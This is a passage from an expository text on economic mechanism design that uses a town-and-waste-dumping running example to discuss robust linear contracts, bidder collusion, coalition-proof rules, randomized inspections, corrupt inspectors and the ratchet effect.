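He switches to the bridge under the bonus, and the town's income collapses. Under the half share, he stays with the known method, and the town is protected against every other discovery too. He can always earn 25, so he will switch only to a method that leaves him at least 25 after costs. Since costs can't be negative, his pay must also be at least 25. The town keeps as much as it pays him, so it gets at least 25 too. Under the bonus, it can be sure of only about 3.3.

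For one known action with cost *c* and average output *y*, Carroll's formula for the best share is √(*c*/*y*), and the guarantee is (√*y* - √*c*)². With a cost of 25 and an average output of 100, the best share is 0.5 and the guarantee is 25. A share of 0.4 would guarantee only 22.5, and a share of 0.6 only 23.3.

The proof that no more complicated contract does better is mostly geometric. Any contract can be drawn as a curve of pay against output. An unknown action can mix outcomes, so its average pay and output can fall anywhere in the region that the curve spans. The principal's worst case lies on the edge of that region. Suppose she replaces the contract with the straight line that touches the edge there. The line never pays less than the curve did, so the agent's guaranteed earnings can't fall. Along the line the principal's income rises with the agent's pay, so her worst case can't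 get worse either. If the line includes a lump sum, she can drop it without changing what the agent does.

The guarantee doesn't weaken over time, because discovering another method can't lower the most the contractor could earn. It also holds if he learns imperfectly, as long as he is a no-regret learner. His average gain then ends up no lower than the 25 he could have made with the known method, and the town's average income is at least as high as his average gain.

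This is a serious answer to reading (c), the claim that a fixed rule fails once agents find an unlisted action that benefits them. But it changes what it means for a rule to hold. The contract limits the damage but doesn't ensure that the contractor works as the town intended. He may still discover something that cuts the town's income from 50 to 25, and the town will have to accept the loss.

#### What the guarantee costs

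A town that knew the contractor had no other methods could pay him slightly more than 25 and keep almost 75. With the half share it keeps 50, so it gives up about 25 on every contract to protect itself against other methods he may not have.

The guarantee also shrinks if unknown actions can benefit the agent privately. Suppose the contractor might find a way to pocket scrap worth up to 24 to him. Carroll's formula still applies after adding 24 to the cost of the known method, so the best share rises to 0.7 and the guarantee falls from 25 to 9. If the private benefit could reach 75, no contract would guarantee the town anything. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit cases where an agent might steal the entire output.

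This condition matters for enforcement because the profit from dumping waste is a private benefit. An enforcer may gain some guarantee, but only if it can put an upper limit on what any violation could be worth.

Carroll's result also requires a minimum on the agent's pay. Without one, the town would do better by selling the contractor the right to all the scrap for a fixed fee of 75. Finally, the output the principal measures has to reflect everything she cares about. Otherwise the agent may neglect whatever isn't measured, as the homeowner's contractor does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper.

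The nearest equivalent for an enforcer is to charge in proportion to measured harm, instead of fining whoever crosses a legal limit. Firms then have no limit to stay just inside, as a large share of them did in He's simulation.

Carroll finds that offering the agent a menu of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing the contract at random can improve it by an arbitrarily large amount, even when every contract in the draw is linear. Randomising helps if the agent's unknown actions already exist when the principal makes the draw, but not if an adversary sees the drawn contract first and then comes up with the action that damages it most.

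### Bidding rings

In the cases so far, agents could not make deals with each other. In a second-price auction, two bidders who talk to each other can cheat the seller while each plays a best response.

Suppose one bidder values the painting at 100 and her rival values it at 80. If both bid their values, she wins, pays 80 and gains 20. If he stays away and there is no minimum price, she still bids 100 but pays nothing. Together they are 80 better off, and she can pay him 30 of that in advance. If he took the money and bid anyway, he would have to bid more than 100 to win, and would then pay 100 for a painting worth 80 to him. She has no reason to change her bid, since it is already her value. So the collusion is stable in the sense defined earlier.

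In a first-price auction the same agreement is much more fragile. His absence helps her only if she lowers her bid. If she bids 5, he can bid 6 and gain 74. If she bids 80 to keep him out, the seller receives 80, as it would from honest bidders in the second-price auction. The ring therefore needs someone to control the bids, or a series of auctions in which a cheat would lose later profits.

Several papers make this comparison formally. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) shows that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed auctions where the winner pays the highest bid. Robinson suggests that this may be why sellers so often use the sealed kind. *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (Von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988) shows that collusion is easy in second-price auctions even if the ring's chosen winner doesn't have the highest value. In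 the example, the ring could choose the bidder with a value of 80 and have him bid 200. His partner would have to pay 200 to take the painting from him, so she doesn't bid and he gets it for nothing.

Both of these bidders belonged to the ring, but real rings often face outsiders. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, study rings that include only some of the bidders and can't control their members' bids. Such a ring can eliminate all competition among its members at a second-price auction but not at a first-price one. Lopomo, Marx and Sun (2011), in *Bidder collusion at first-price auctions*, show that in simple settings a ring that can't control its members' bids gains nothing over ordinary competition at a first-price auction.

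The designer therefore faces a tradeoff. The second-price auction makes it easy for each bidder to be honest, but it also makes it easy for groups to collude. The first-price auction makes collusion harder but gives every bidder a reason to bid less than the item is worth to her. Careful procedures can make this tradeoff less severe. Marshall and Marx (2009), in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, find that the procedures for registering bidders and revealing information during a sale can completely prevent certain kinds of collusion in second-price and ascending auctions. Careless procedures can make the same kinds of collusion easier.

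The laboratory evidence gives sellers less reason to rely on first-price bidders betraying each other. *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* reports experiments in which letting bidders talk lowered prices only to a limited extent. When bidders could also transfer money after the auction, the price was zero in over 70% of auctions of both types, and revenue was less than a fifth of what it had been without communication. In theory the transfers should have made no difference, because nobody has an incentive to pay once the auction has ended. The bidders apparently trusted each other more than the theory predicts.

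### Coalitions in public decisions

An auctioneer can change the format, but Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1979 that the difficulty is more general for public decisions.

Suppose three residents have to decide whether to build a footbridge. After paying their share of the cost, Ann and Ben would each gain 10 from it and Carl would lose 50. Under a standard rule, the council asks each resident to report a gain or loss and builds the bridge if the reports add up to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the net loss this causes the others, according to the others' reports. Honest reports add up to -30, so the council doesn't build. If Ann alone claims 60, the total is 20 and the council builds, but she has to pay 40 and gains only 10 from the bridge.

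If Ann and Ben both claim 60, the total is 70. Without Ann's report it would be 10, so the council would build anyway and she owes nothing. The same is true of Ben. Each of them gains 10, Carl loses 50, and neither Ann nor Ben would gain by going back to an honest report.

The council can't fix this by adjusting the charges. If it wants the efficient decision every time, and wants honesty to be best for each resident whatever the others report, it must pay Ben the benefit the others report from the decision, plus an extra amount (possibly negative) that may depend on their reports but not on his. Suppose Ann adds 1 to her report. To keep Ben's payment the same, the extra amount must fall by 1 if the bridge goes ahead and stay unchanged if it doesn't. But Ben's report can determine whether the bridge goes ahead, and the extra amount can't depend on his report, so it can't meet both requirements.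 In some cases, therefore, a pair will gain by misreporting and sharing the money.

### Rules that allow for coalitions

Green and Laffont's result applies only to rules that are always efficient and that make honesty best whatever anyone else does, so it leaves open whether other fixed rules can hold against groups. Later work looks at what a principal can achieve by relaxing those requirements or by taking advantage of the colluders' own problems.

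Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, note that the revelation principle, applied to groups, assumes either that agents can't enforce side agreements or that the principal can prevent them at no cost. In their model, agents can collude, but each has private information that the others can't see, which makes collusion harder. In the bidding ring, the lower bidder's compensation might depend on how much he gives up by staying away, so he has a reason to claim that his value is 95 instead of 80. The ring therefore has to solve its own mechanism design problem before it can cheat the seller. Laffont and Martimort work out which contracts can withstand such collusion, both when the principal must offer every agent the same contract and when she can treat them differently.

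Their second paper, *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000), deals with a public good whose values to two agents are positively correlated, such as a bridge that two neighbours would both use. Without collusion, the principal can check each neighbour's report against the other's and reach a fully efficient decision. If the neighbours agree on their answers, the check fails, and the best rule that withstands collusion is less than fully efficient.

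The same paper proves a version of the revelation principle for groups. The principal loses nothing by using only rules that give agents no reason to collude, in the paper's weak sense of collusion. If she can predict the deal agents would make under another rule, she can write its result into her own. Fixed rules can therefore account for collusion in advance, as they can for individual lying, but the outcome may be worse than if agents could not collude.

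In 2006, Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim reached a more optimistic result: in a large class of cases, collusion leaves the principal no worse off, whether or not the agents' private information is correlated. They assume that the agents are indifferent to risk and collude over what to report after each has agreed to take part. Agents who could also agree to boycott the scheme would be harder to deal with. If only some of the agents collude, the principal has to protect the others with a rule under which honest reporting remains best for them even after they learn what everyone reported.

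The idea is to make the group as a whole pay for the harm it does, so that side deals only move money between its members. Take the three sites whose operators telephone each other after the morning visit. Suppose each violation does 15 of harm, and a sensor downstream measures the total without showing who caused it. The town keeps its random inspections but also charges the three sites jointly for the measured harm. On a day with a call, two sites violate and gain 20 between them, and the group pays 30. However they share this out, the arrangement loses 10 a day, so the sites gain nothing by setting it up.

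The joint charge wouldn't be enough without the inspections. If the sites split it equally, a site that violates alone gains 10 and pays only 5 of the 15. The inspections deter that site, and the joint charge deters the ring, provided that the sites can afford the charge and can't tamper with the sensor.

### Two agents who inflate their reports

Collusion doesn't always require an agreement. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) gives an example using a rule that the economists Susan Athey and Ilya Segal designed to keep agents honest over many rounds. In the simplest version, three agents called Blue, Red and Green have to decide on a project after two rounds of reports. If the project goes ahead, Green loses 6, and Blue and Red each gain either 4 or 1 depending on how their circumstances turn out. The project is worth doing only if both gain 4. At the start, everyone knows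 that Blue and Red each have a one-half chance of gaining 4.

In each round, Blue and Red report their current chance of being the kind of agent who gains 4. An agent pays for raising its report and receives money for lowering it, because a higher chance makes the project more likely and the project harms the others on balance. The price per unit is twice the other agent's previous report, so each agent in effect trades at a price its partner sets.

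In the first round, both claim that their chance is zero. Each lowers its report by one half at a price of 1 and collects 0.5. Because both reported zero, the price in the second round is zero, and both raise their reports to 1 without paying anything. The project goes ahead and is worth 2.5 on average to each of them. Each ends up with close to 3, minus a share of the other's 0.5, compared with 1 from honest reporting. The three agents together lose 1 on average, whereas honest reports would have gained them 0.5.

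Blue and Red don't have to discuss this. Once Blue has reported zero, Red can raise its own report without losing anything, so the strategy "claim 1 if the other has just claimed 0" is never worse than honesty and is sometimes better. If Blue expects this response, it gains by reporting zero first. Two learning programs could plausibly reach the same pattern by trial and error, although Csóka's argument concerns agents who reason it out.

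He repairs the rule by changing how it sets the price. In one version, the price depends on the average of the other agent's previous and current reports. If both agents alternate between reporting 0 and 1, that average is always one half, so they buy and sell at the same price and gain nothing from alternating.

More generally, the repaired rule guarantees each honest agent a certain expected payoff no matter what the others do, and these guarantees add up to the largest total the whole group could achieve. If some agents form a coalition, the honest agents outside it still receive at least their guarantees. That leaves the coalition at most the sum of its own members' guarantees, which they could have had by being honest.

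This doesn't contradict Green and Laffont. Under the repaired rule, honesty carries a guarantee and is a best response to honest partners, but it isn't necessarily the best response to every behaviour. The designer must also know each agent's starting chances, a weakness that Csóka admits he hasn't removed. An inspector visiting a site for the first time will rarely know them.

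## The case for fixed rules with unpredictable inspections

An enforcer that inspects at random needs to know the largest gain a violation could bring and the fine it can collect, but not any agent's circumstances or starting chances. Agents can know the whole rule, as long as they can't predict where the next inspection will be.

Suppose one inspector covers three sites. If he stands at the same site every day, operators take their waste to the other two and earn 10. If he instead moves around by instinct, he might never visit the same site two days running. Each site would still get a visit on one day in three, but it would be safe to violate there the day after a visit. An operator who violated only on those days, and obeyed on the rest, when the chance of a visit is one half, would earn 3.3 a day on average. If the inspector instead picks a site by throwing a die each morning, he visits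 each one just as often, but violating on any given day loses 3.3 on average.

### Solving the inspection game

The basic inspection game has one town and one site, and each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The site's payoffs are the usual ones. Suppose a visit costs the town 2. An undetected violation does 15 of harm, but an inspector who catches a violation stops it after 5. The town's payoff doesn't include income from fines.

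| | Site obeys | Site violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Town inspects | Site 0, town -2 | Site -30, town -7 |
| Town stays away | Site 0, town 0 | Site 10, town -15 |

As before, the site is indifferent between violating and complying if the town inspects with probability 0.25, which is the gain from violating divided by the fine. If the site violates with probability *q*, the town loses an average of 2 + 5*q* a day if it inspects and 15*q* if it doesn't. These losses are equal at *q* = 0.2, so in equilibrium the site violates on average one day in five, and the town loses an average of 3 a day whether or not it inspects.

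If the town announces that it will inspect with probability 0.25 and keeps to it, its inspections no longer depend on the site violating one day in five. The site gains nothing by violating, so it obeys, and the town pays only for inspections, which cost 0.5 a day. At this probability the site does equally well either way, so the result assumes that it chooses to obey. Raising the probability to 0.26 makes obeying strictly better for the site and raises the town's cost to 0.52. The site averages 0 with or without the announcement, so the town's saving doesn't leave it worse off.

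The announcement also restores Becker's argument for high fines, which fails without commitment. With a fine of 80, the town can announce an inspection probability of 0.125 and pay 0.25 a day.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, explains why only the inspector can announce its strategy. The other player has already promised to comply, so it can't openly threaten to break its word, while the inspector has no reason to hide how often it inspects. The announcement has to be believable, so von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or a similar device whose odds the other side can verify. Besides arms control, Avenhaus and colleagues list auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance as applications of this theory.

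#### When the visits can run out

Treaties often allow a fixed number of inspections, and the inspected party can count them. Von Stengel solves this version too. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use in four days, and a site caught violating cannot violate again. The best schedule spreads the probability of a visit over the four days as follows.

| Day | Chance that the visit falls on this day | Safe days left afterwards |
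| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/7 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4/7 | 0 |

If the inspector commits to this schedule, the site obeys until the visit and then violates on every remaining day. It earns (30 + 20 + 10)/7, or about 8.6, over the four days. Independent daily draws with probability 0.25 also average one visit in four days, but the site earns nothing under them because a visit today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow. An inspector who covers four sites and draws one at random each day automatically gives each site these odds. An inspector with only one visit available per four-day period can't use independent draws, because they would sometimes require more than one.

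In von Stengel's solution, the inspection schedule depends only on how many days and visits remain, so in practice the inspector can follow it without knowing how many violations he has missed. This works as long as the penalty is proportional to what the violator would have gained.

### Concentrating inspections when there are too few

With five sites, a random draw gives each a detection probability of 0.2, and all five violate at a profit of 2 each. The town would do better if it announced that it will never visit the fifth site and drew at random among the other four. Their detection probability would rise to 0.25, just enough to make them obey. The fifth site would violate every day and earn 10, but the town would have one violation a day instead of five.

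The town should publish the list of sites it covers but keep the order of its visits secret. If it secretly left out a different site every day, each site would again face a 0.2 probability of inspection and would violate.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes this argument about school tests, using speeding drivers as a metaphor. If a test covers 10 of 100 possible topics and gives one point for each topic a student knows, a student who doesn't know which topics will come up expects 0.1 points from learning any one of them. If the effort of learning a topic is as bad for her as losing 0.05 points, she learns all 100, but she would learn only 10 if the teacher announced the topics. If the effort is as bad as losing 0.3 points, she learns 10 topics if the teacher announces them and none otherwise. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements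 to students who find learning hard.

#### Crackdowns

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, apply similar reasoning to the police. In their opening example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would commit one unless they were certain of being caught. Half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two groups apart. If they check at random, everyone has a one-half chance of being caught, and 50 people offend. If they check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else, only 25 offend. A 51st check would let the police add one person to the group they always check, lowering the expected number of offenders to 24.5.

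Concentrating inspections doesn't always help. Suppose half the sites gain 4 from a violation and half gain 12, and the town can't tell which are which. With a fine of 40, an inspection probability of 0.1 deters the first kind and 0.3 deters both.

| Average inspection probability | Share violating, same probability for all | Share violating, best split | Best split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100% | 75% | Half the sites at 0.1, half never |
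| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | All at 0.1 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 25% | Half at 0.1, half at 0.3 |

Inspecting every site with the same probability of 0.05 or 0.2 wastes visits, because each value lies between two levels at which behaviour changes. Splitting the sites into groups allows each group's probability to be set at one of those levels. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups, whatever the distribution of gains.

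An older explanation, held by some criminologists, is that a crackdown is a bluff, in which a show of force leads people to overestimate the risk after the police have gone. Learning would undermine this effect, and Eeckhout and colleagues note that the criminologist Lawrence Sherman warned that overuse could exhaust the bluff. Their own model matters for agents that learn because nobody in it is fooled. People outside the crackdown know that they are safe and offend accordingly, but total crime is still lower than under uniform policing.

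The paper's evidence comes from police radar controls in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003, some of which the police announced in advance. Announced and unannounced controls together covered 6.5 million cars and produced 206,146 tickets. The police planned the announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them fairly mechanically across roads and times, with no apparent link to where drivers were most likely to speed. The paper compares speeding inside and outside the announced controls to estimate the effect of additional enforcement. The estimated benefit in lives saved was close to the cost. This supports the level of enforcement the police had chosen, but it doesn't show whether announced controls work better than secret ones.

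The theory also assumes that offenders can't easily switch groups, which made eye colour a convenient choice. But drivers can take another road, and if the four inspected operators can truck their waste to the fifth site, concentrating the inspections only moves the dumping. The town then needs enough visits to cover every site at 0.25. Trials in India and Chile have tested how people respond to predictable and unpredictable enforcement.

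Another way to concentrate enforcement is to go after the worst offender, which Lemos and Stein (2010) call a "strategic" model. If the police stop only the fastest car, each driver wants to be a little slower than somebody else, and since no driver can count on the others' speed, they all slow down. Lemos and Stein call this "cascaded retreat". Targeting the worst offender would also put pressure on a cartel of sites. If five sites agreed to dump equal amounts, any one could escape the fine by dumping slightly less than the rest. But the inspector has to be able to rank the sites before he visits, which a town with one inspector and no camera can't do.

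### Combining random and scheduled inspections

Many real inspections follow a timetable. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) examines when that makes sense. In the model, a firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's belief about the quality of its product. Quality is either high or low and changes by chance, but effort makes high quality more likely. Inspections are expensive and reveal the current quality to everyone. The regulator wants the firm to make full effort throughout and commits to an inspection policy at the start.

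If the regulator cares only about incentives, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random with a constant hazard rate, so that the chance of an inspection in the next week is the same however long ago the last one was. A timetable encourages window dressing, where firms work hard before an inspection and relax after it. But a regulator may also value the information itself, and random visits often come when there is little to find out. Suppose a firm's quality is redrawn every ten weeks on average, and full effort gives it an 80% chance of high quality at each redraw. A week after the firm passes an inspection, there is a 98% chance that its quality is still high, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from another visit. That chance falls to 87% after ten weeks and eventually settles at 80%.

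When both concerns matter, the best policy divides firms into two lists. Firms that have just been inspected get a "holiday" of known length. When it ends, the regulator inspects some of them at once and moves the rest to a second list, from which it draws at random with a constant hazard rate. If firms need little encouragement, the best policy approaches a purely scheduled one. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene checks as an example of random inspection and, for scheduled inspection, the checks that American aviation rules require every 400 to 600 flight hours.

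An inspection holiday would be a bad idea for waste dumping. The firm in the model works during its holiday because quality lasts, so today's work improves its chances at an inspection weeks from now. Dumping that leaves no trace by the next visit doesn't hurt a site's chances at that inspection, so a site with ten guaranteed free days would violate on all ten and earn 100. The case for mixing in scheduled visits therefore depends on how long evidence of bad conduct lasts.

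### Inspectors who stay at home

Everything so far assumes that the inspector actually inspects whichever site is drawn. If every site obeys, he could skip the inspections and report no violations, and his reports would always be correct. In the inspection game without commitment, actual violations give the inspector a reason to work, but an announced rule that deters everyone removes that reason.

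*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when looking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor sees. The contract relies on secretly staging a few violations. For example, a shop owner who wants an employee to watch the till can sometimes take money from it herself and pay him according to whether he notices.

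In the town's case, suppose a visit takes effort that the inspector values at 1. On one day in ten, chosen at random, the town secretly asks the site to dump a harmless drum of dyed water. It pays the inspector 12 whenever his report matches what it arranged. Visiting is worth 12 - 1 = 11 to him. If he stays at home, he earns an average of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 by always reporting a clean site, or 1.2 by always reporting a violation, so he visits. The town can recover most of the money by cutting his basic pay by 11. If he finds real dumping, he reports it because he can't tell it from a test. The town knows that it didn't request the dumping, so it fines the site.

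The tests can be rarer if the bonus is larger. With one test in 100 days, the bonus has to exceed 100. Rahman emphasises "virtual enforcement", in which people almost always behave as the principal wants, and the exceptions keep the monitor attentive. In practice, the inspector's willingness to gamble and the town's budget limit how rare the tests can be.

The contract works only if the site keeps the request secret from the inspector. A site loses nothing by tipping him off, and he can then collect every bonus without inspecting, so he would have good reason to pay for the tip. The contract therefore deals with laziness better than with collusion between the inspector and the people he inspects.

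### Inspectors who take bribes

An inspector who visits may take a bribe to stay silent. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested in 1974 that the authority should pay enforcers a premium over what they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* gives their formula. If the authority detects a bribe with probability *p*, and an enforcer who is caught loses both the bribe and the premium, then the premium must be at least *b*(1 - *p*)/*p* to make him refuse a bribe of *b*. At a detection probability of one half, the premium equals the bribe. Becker and Stigler also proposed selling the job for the value of the premium, so that enforcers earn only a market wage overall.

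In the three-site example, the town might detect half of all bribes to the inspector, but too late to recover the evidence against the site. A site caught dumping owes 40 unless it bribes him. Since he catches it one day in three, being caught must cost it at least 30 to cancel the gain of 10 from dumping. The town therefore has to pay him a daily premium of 30. He will still accept a bribe above 30, but dumping is unprofitable for a site that has to pay that much.

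*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) studies whether the principal can do this more cheaply by varying the monitor's incentives at random and telling only the monitor the result. Suppose the town draws the inspector's premium each morning. It is 0 with probability one quarter, 20 with probability one quarter and 30 with probability one half, for an average of 20. A site that has been caught can offer the inspector one bribe, without knowing his premium. If he refuses, the site pays the fine.

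| Bribe offered | Chance that the inspector accepts | Average cost to the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A token amount | 0.25 | 30 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 30 |

A low offer saves money if the inspector takes it but usually leads to the full fine, and a high offer wastes money on an inspector who would have settled for less. The site can't get its average cost below 30, so it doesn't dump, and the town has cut the average premium by a third. With more premium levels, the average premium could fall to 30 - 10 ln 4, or about 16, a saving of 46%. An earlier version, Ortner and Chassang (2016), describes the benefits as potentially large, which is consistent with this example. The saving depends on the fine, the gain and how often the inspector visits.

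The lottery is still a fixed rule, and the site can know its odds exactly. It works for the same reason that collusion is harder in Laffont and Martimort's model, where the colluders can't see each other's private information. Here the principal deliberately creates that private information.

Whether a lottery helps depends on what the site was already unsure about. Suppose a third of inspectors have no scruples about bribes, a sixth would want an extra 10 to take one, and half would want an extra 20. A flat premium of 10 is then enough to deter dumping. If the town instead pays a premium of 0 or 20 with equal probability, the average premium is unchanged, but two in three inspectors will accept a bribe of 20. The site's average cost when caught falls to 26.7, so dumping becomes profitable under the lottery, at 1.1 a day.

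Ortner and Chassang recognise that a principal can't observe such patterns, and offer a way to evaluate policies from unverified reports of crime. In an early version of the paper, they treat a small change to a policy as an improvement if, other things equal, it goes with more reports, because a successful bribe removes a report. Their method also gives an enforcer a reason to try different lotteries before settling on one.

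The outcome also depends on how the site and the inspector bargain. If they could make a binding deal before the inspector learned the day's premium, he would compare the bribe with the average premium, and a bribe of 20 would be enough. If the inspector sets the bribe, he can demand almost 40, which deters dumping without any premium but tempts him to extort money from sites that have done nothing wrong. The *Online Appendix* (2017) to the paper extends the model to other bargaining arrangements and to extortion of innocent people.

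### What agents gain by learning the odds

A site that works out the three-site inspector's odds learns only that violating loses money. The only other secret is the next throw of the die, which past throws don't help predict.

The town should even want the sites to know the odds. At a detection probability of 0.26, a UCB1 learner could keep trying violations for hundreds of thousands of days before it learned to stop. Announcing the odds avoids this if the site believes the announcement, so the site must be able to check that the draws are honest. For instance, the town could seal a record of each morning's throw and open it that evening while the site watches. If capacity is too low, however, a site that knows the odds will see that it should violate, as it would with the five-site inspector. The town would then be better off if the site overestimated its risk.

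Random timing also doesn't help the inspector find evidence once he arrives. Suppose a site has a lookout on the road and can sometimes hide the waste before the inspector gets there. With three sites and a fine of 40, dumping stays unprofitable only if he finds the evidence on at least 75% of his visits to a site that is dumping. With two sites, 50% is enough. An enforcer that expects agents to get better at passing inspections can therefore partly offset this in advance by inspecting more often than the threshold requires or setting a higher fine.

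That protection fails if the site learns to hide the waste every time, because the detection probability is then zero. Adding a second inspector or randomizing the inspections better won't help. The telephone ring also reduces the detection probability to zero, but the joint charge for measured harm would still deter it.

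## The case for rules that change, and how changing rules are gamed

If a site has learned to hide its waste from every inspection, the inspector could learn to look in the new hiding place, but the site might then find another. The argument for revising rules is that an enforcer who keeps learning can make it unprofitable for the site to keep finding new hiding places. But agents can also learn how the enforcer revises its rules.

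### When a firm can redesign its violation

Jin and colleagues find three possible outcomes for this race: full compliance, harm until recognition, and persistent redesign. All three are Markov perfect equilibria, in which each side's choice depends only on the current situation, such as whether the regulator has recognised the current violation. A simplified version based on the waste example shows how each can arise. Its formulas and numbers are not from the paper, whose exact conditions may differ.

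Suppose a site gains 10 a day by dumping waste in a way the inspector doesn't yet recognise. Each day he recognises it with probability *p*. Once he does, the site pays the fine of 40, and he will spot that method immediately if the site tries it again. The site can either obey from then on or spend 60 on a new method that he doesn't yet recognise.

A method lasts 1/*p* days on average, so it brings in 10/*p* before the fine. If the operator doesn't discount future money, the first method is worth using when 10/*p* exceeds 40, which means *p* is below 0.25. Each later method also costs 60 to develop, so it is worth using only when 10/*p* exceeds 100, which means *p* is below 0.10. For a daily gain *g*, a fine *f* and a redesign cost *c*, the two thresholds are *g*/*f* and *g*/(*f* + *c*).

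| Daily chance of recognition | Average income from one method | What the site does | Days of dumping in 1,000 | Cases in 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 250 | Redesigns every time | 1,000 | 40 |
| 0.08 | 125 | Redesigns every time | 1,000 | 80 |
| 0.12 | 83 | Stops after one fine | 8 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 33 | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Raising the probability from 0.04 to 0.08 doubles the town's caseload but doesn't prevent any days of dumping. Raising it to 0.12 ends the dumping after about eight days. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where more monitoring moves the firm from persistent redesign to doing harm until the harm is recognized, but only if investment crosses a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. This makes pilot schemes hard to interpret, because a town that tried 0.08 and saw no improvement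 might give up even though 0.12 would have worked.

This result depends on the limit on fines. At a recognition probability of 0.04, a fine above 250 would stop the site from ever starting, so a town that could collect any fine would never have to deal with redesigns.

When redesign is cheaper, the town needs more monitoring. If software cuts the cost of a new method from 60 to 20, the lower threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.167. A town with a probability of 0.12, which used to stop each site after one fine, now faces persistent redesign. As the cost approaches zero, the lower threshold approaches 0.25, and harm until recognition disappears as a separate outcome. Jin and colleagues also find that the regulator's threshold rises when the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper.

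Recognition may also depend on human reviewers. Suppose 100 sites each send out ten loads of waste a day, including one illegal load. Software flags suspicious loads, and reviewers have time to check a random 24 of the flagged loads.

| Illegal loads flagged | Legal loads flagged | Flags a day | Daily chance of recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 4% | 48 | 0.06 |
| 24% | 4% | 60 | 0.096 |
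| 12% | 1% | 21 | 0.12 |

With a redesign cost of 60, the town needs a probability above 0.10. Doubling the share of illegal loads that the software catches isn't quite enough, because false alarms still take up most of the reviewers' time. Cutting false alarms to a quarter of their previous level is enough, even though the software catches no more illegal loads. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is the bottleneck, the software's precision, especially its false positive rate, matters as much as how intensively it detects.

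#### How much learning adds

If the inspector never learned to recognise new methods, the site would spend 60 on one redesign, recover the money in six days and then dump waste undisturbed. Learning limits how long each method works. The best argument for revising rules is that revision deals with unlisted actions without the enforcer having to foresee them. The town only has to recognise each new method before the site recovers the cost of developing it.

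*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article that uses a similar framework, distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns of conduct. It extends the argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, which are more clearly illegal and where evasion is common. It argues that slow case-by-case enforcement doesn't automatically justify broad rules in advance, and favors having existing agencies learn faster.

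The example assumes that new methods never become harder to recognise. If the site gets better at disguising its waste, a probability that is high enough today may be too low next year. If it runs out of good hiding places, the town's job gets easier.

He's simulation suggests that the benefit of an adaptive design can be modest. It compares precise fixed rules with a design that combines a randomised margin and a guardrail tied to measured outcomes, on the same expected audit budget. Under the combined design, harm to consumers fell by 0.025, to 0.177, and the share of firms just inside the legal limit fell by about 0.03, to 0.380. The share using the loophole strategy rose slightly, to 0.126, and the rate of interventions more than doubled, from 0.041 to 0.098. Removing the guardrail raised harm more than removing the randomised margin did, so much of the improvement came from responding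 to measured harm, which a fixed rule can also do.

### The ratchet effect

An enforcer who learns from agents' conduct gives them a reason to hide what they can do. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after a practice in centrally planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its target could expect a higher one the next year. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985 as a game between a firm that knows its own productivity and a planner that can't commit to next year's terms.

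Suppose a plant may discharge 10 units of waste a year, and the town pays it 2 for each unit below that limit. The plant can cut its discharge by up to 6 units at a cost of 1 per unit, but the town doesn't know this. If the limit stays at 10, the plant cuts 6 units in each of two years and earns 6 a year after costs.

Now suppose the town revises the limit after the first year. If the plant discharged only 4 units that year, the town knows it can manage that, so it sets the new limit at 4 and no longer pays the bonus. The plant earns 6 in the first year and loses 6 in the second, because it still has to pay for the cut. If the plant instead discharges 10 units in the first year, the town leaves the limit alone because it fears closing a plant that can't do better. The plant then makes the cut in the second year, because no later revision will follow, and earns 6 overall.

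So the plant hides its ability, and total discharge over the two years is 14 units instead of 8. A less patient plant, with a discount factor below one half, would make the cut in the first year anyway, because the immediate bonus would matter more to it than the tighter limit.

The town could try to buy the information by offering an extra 6 in the first year to a plant that cuts its discharge to 4, which is just enough to make the efficient plant indifferent between revealing and hiding its ability. But another plant, with costs of 2.5 a unit, could accept the offer, spend 15 on the cut, collect 18 and leave before the tighter limit took effect. Laffont and Tirole identified this strategy in their 1988 paper and called it "take the money and run". They also showed that when a firm's costs can lie anywhere in a range and the regulator can't commit, no first-period scheme gets every type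 of firm to reveal its costs fully.

The ratchet effect does harm because the agent expects the town to use the information against it, as in Baron and Besanko's work on unchanging costs. The effect isn't in itself a reason for a town to ignore what it learns.

### Time inconsistency

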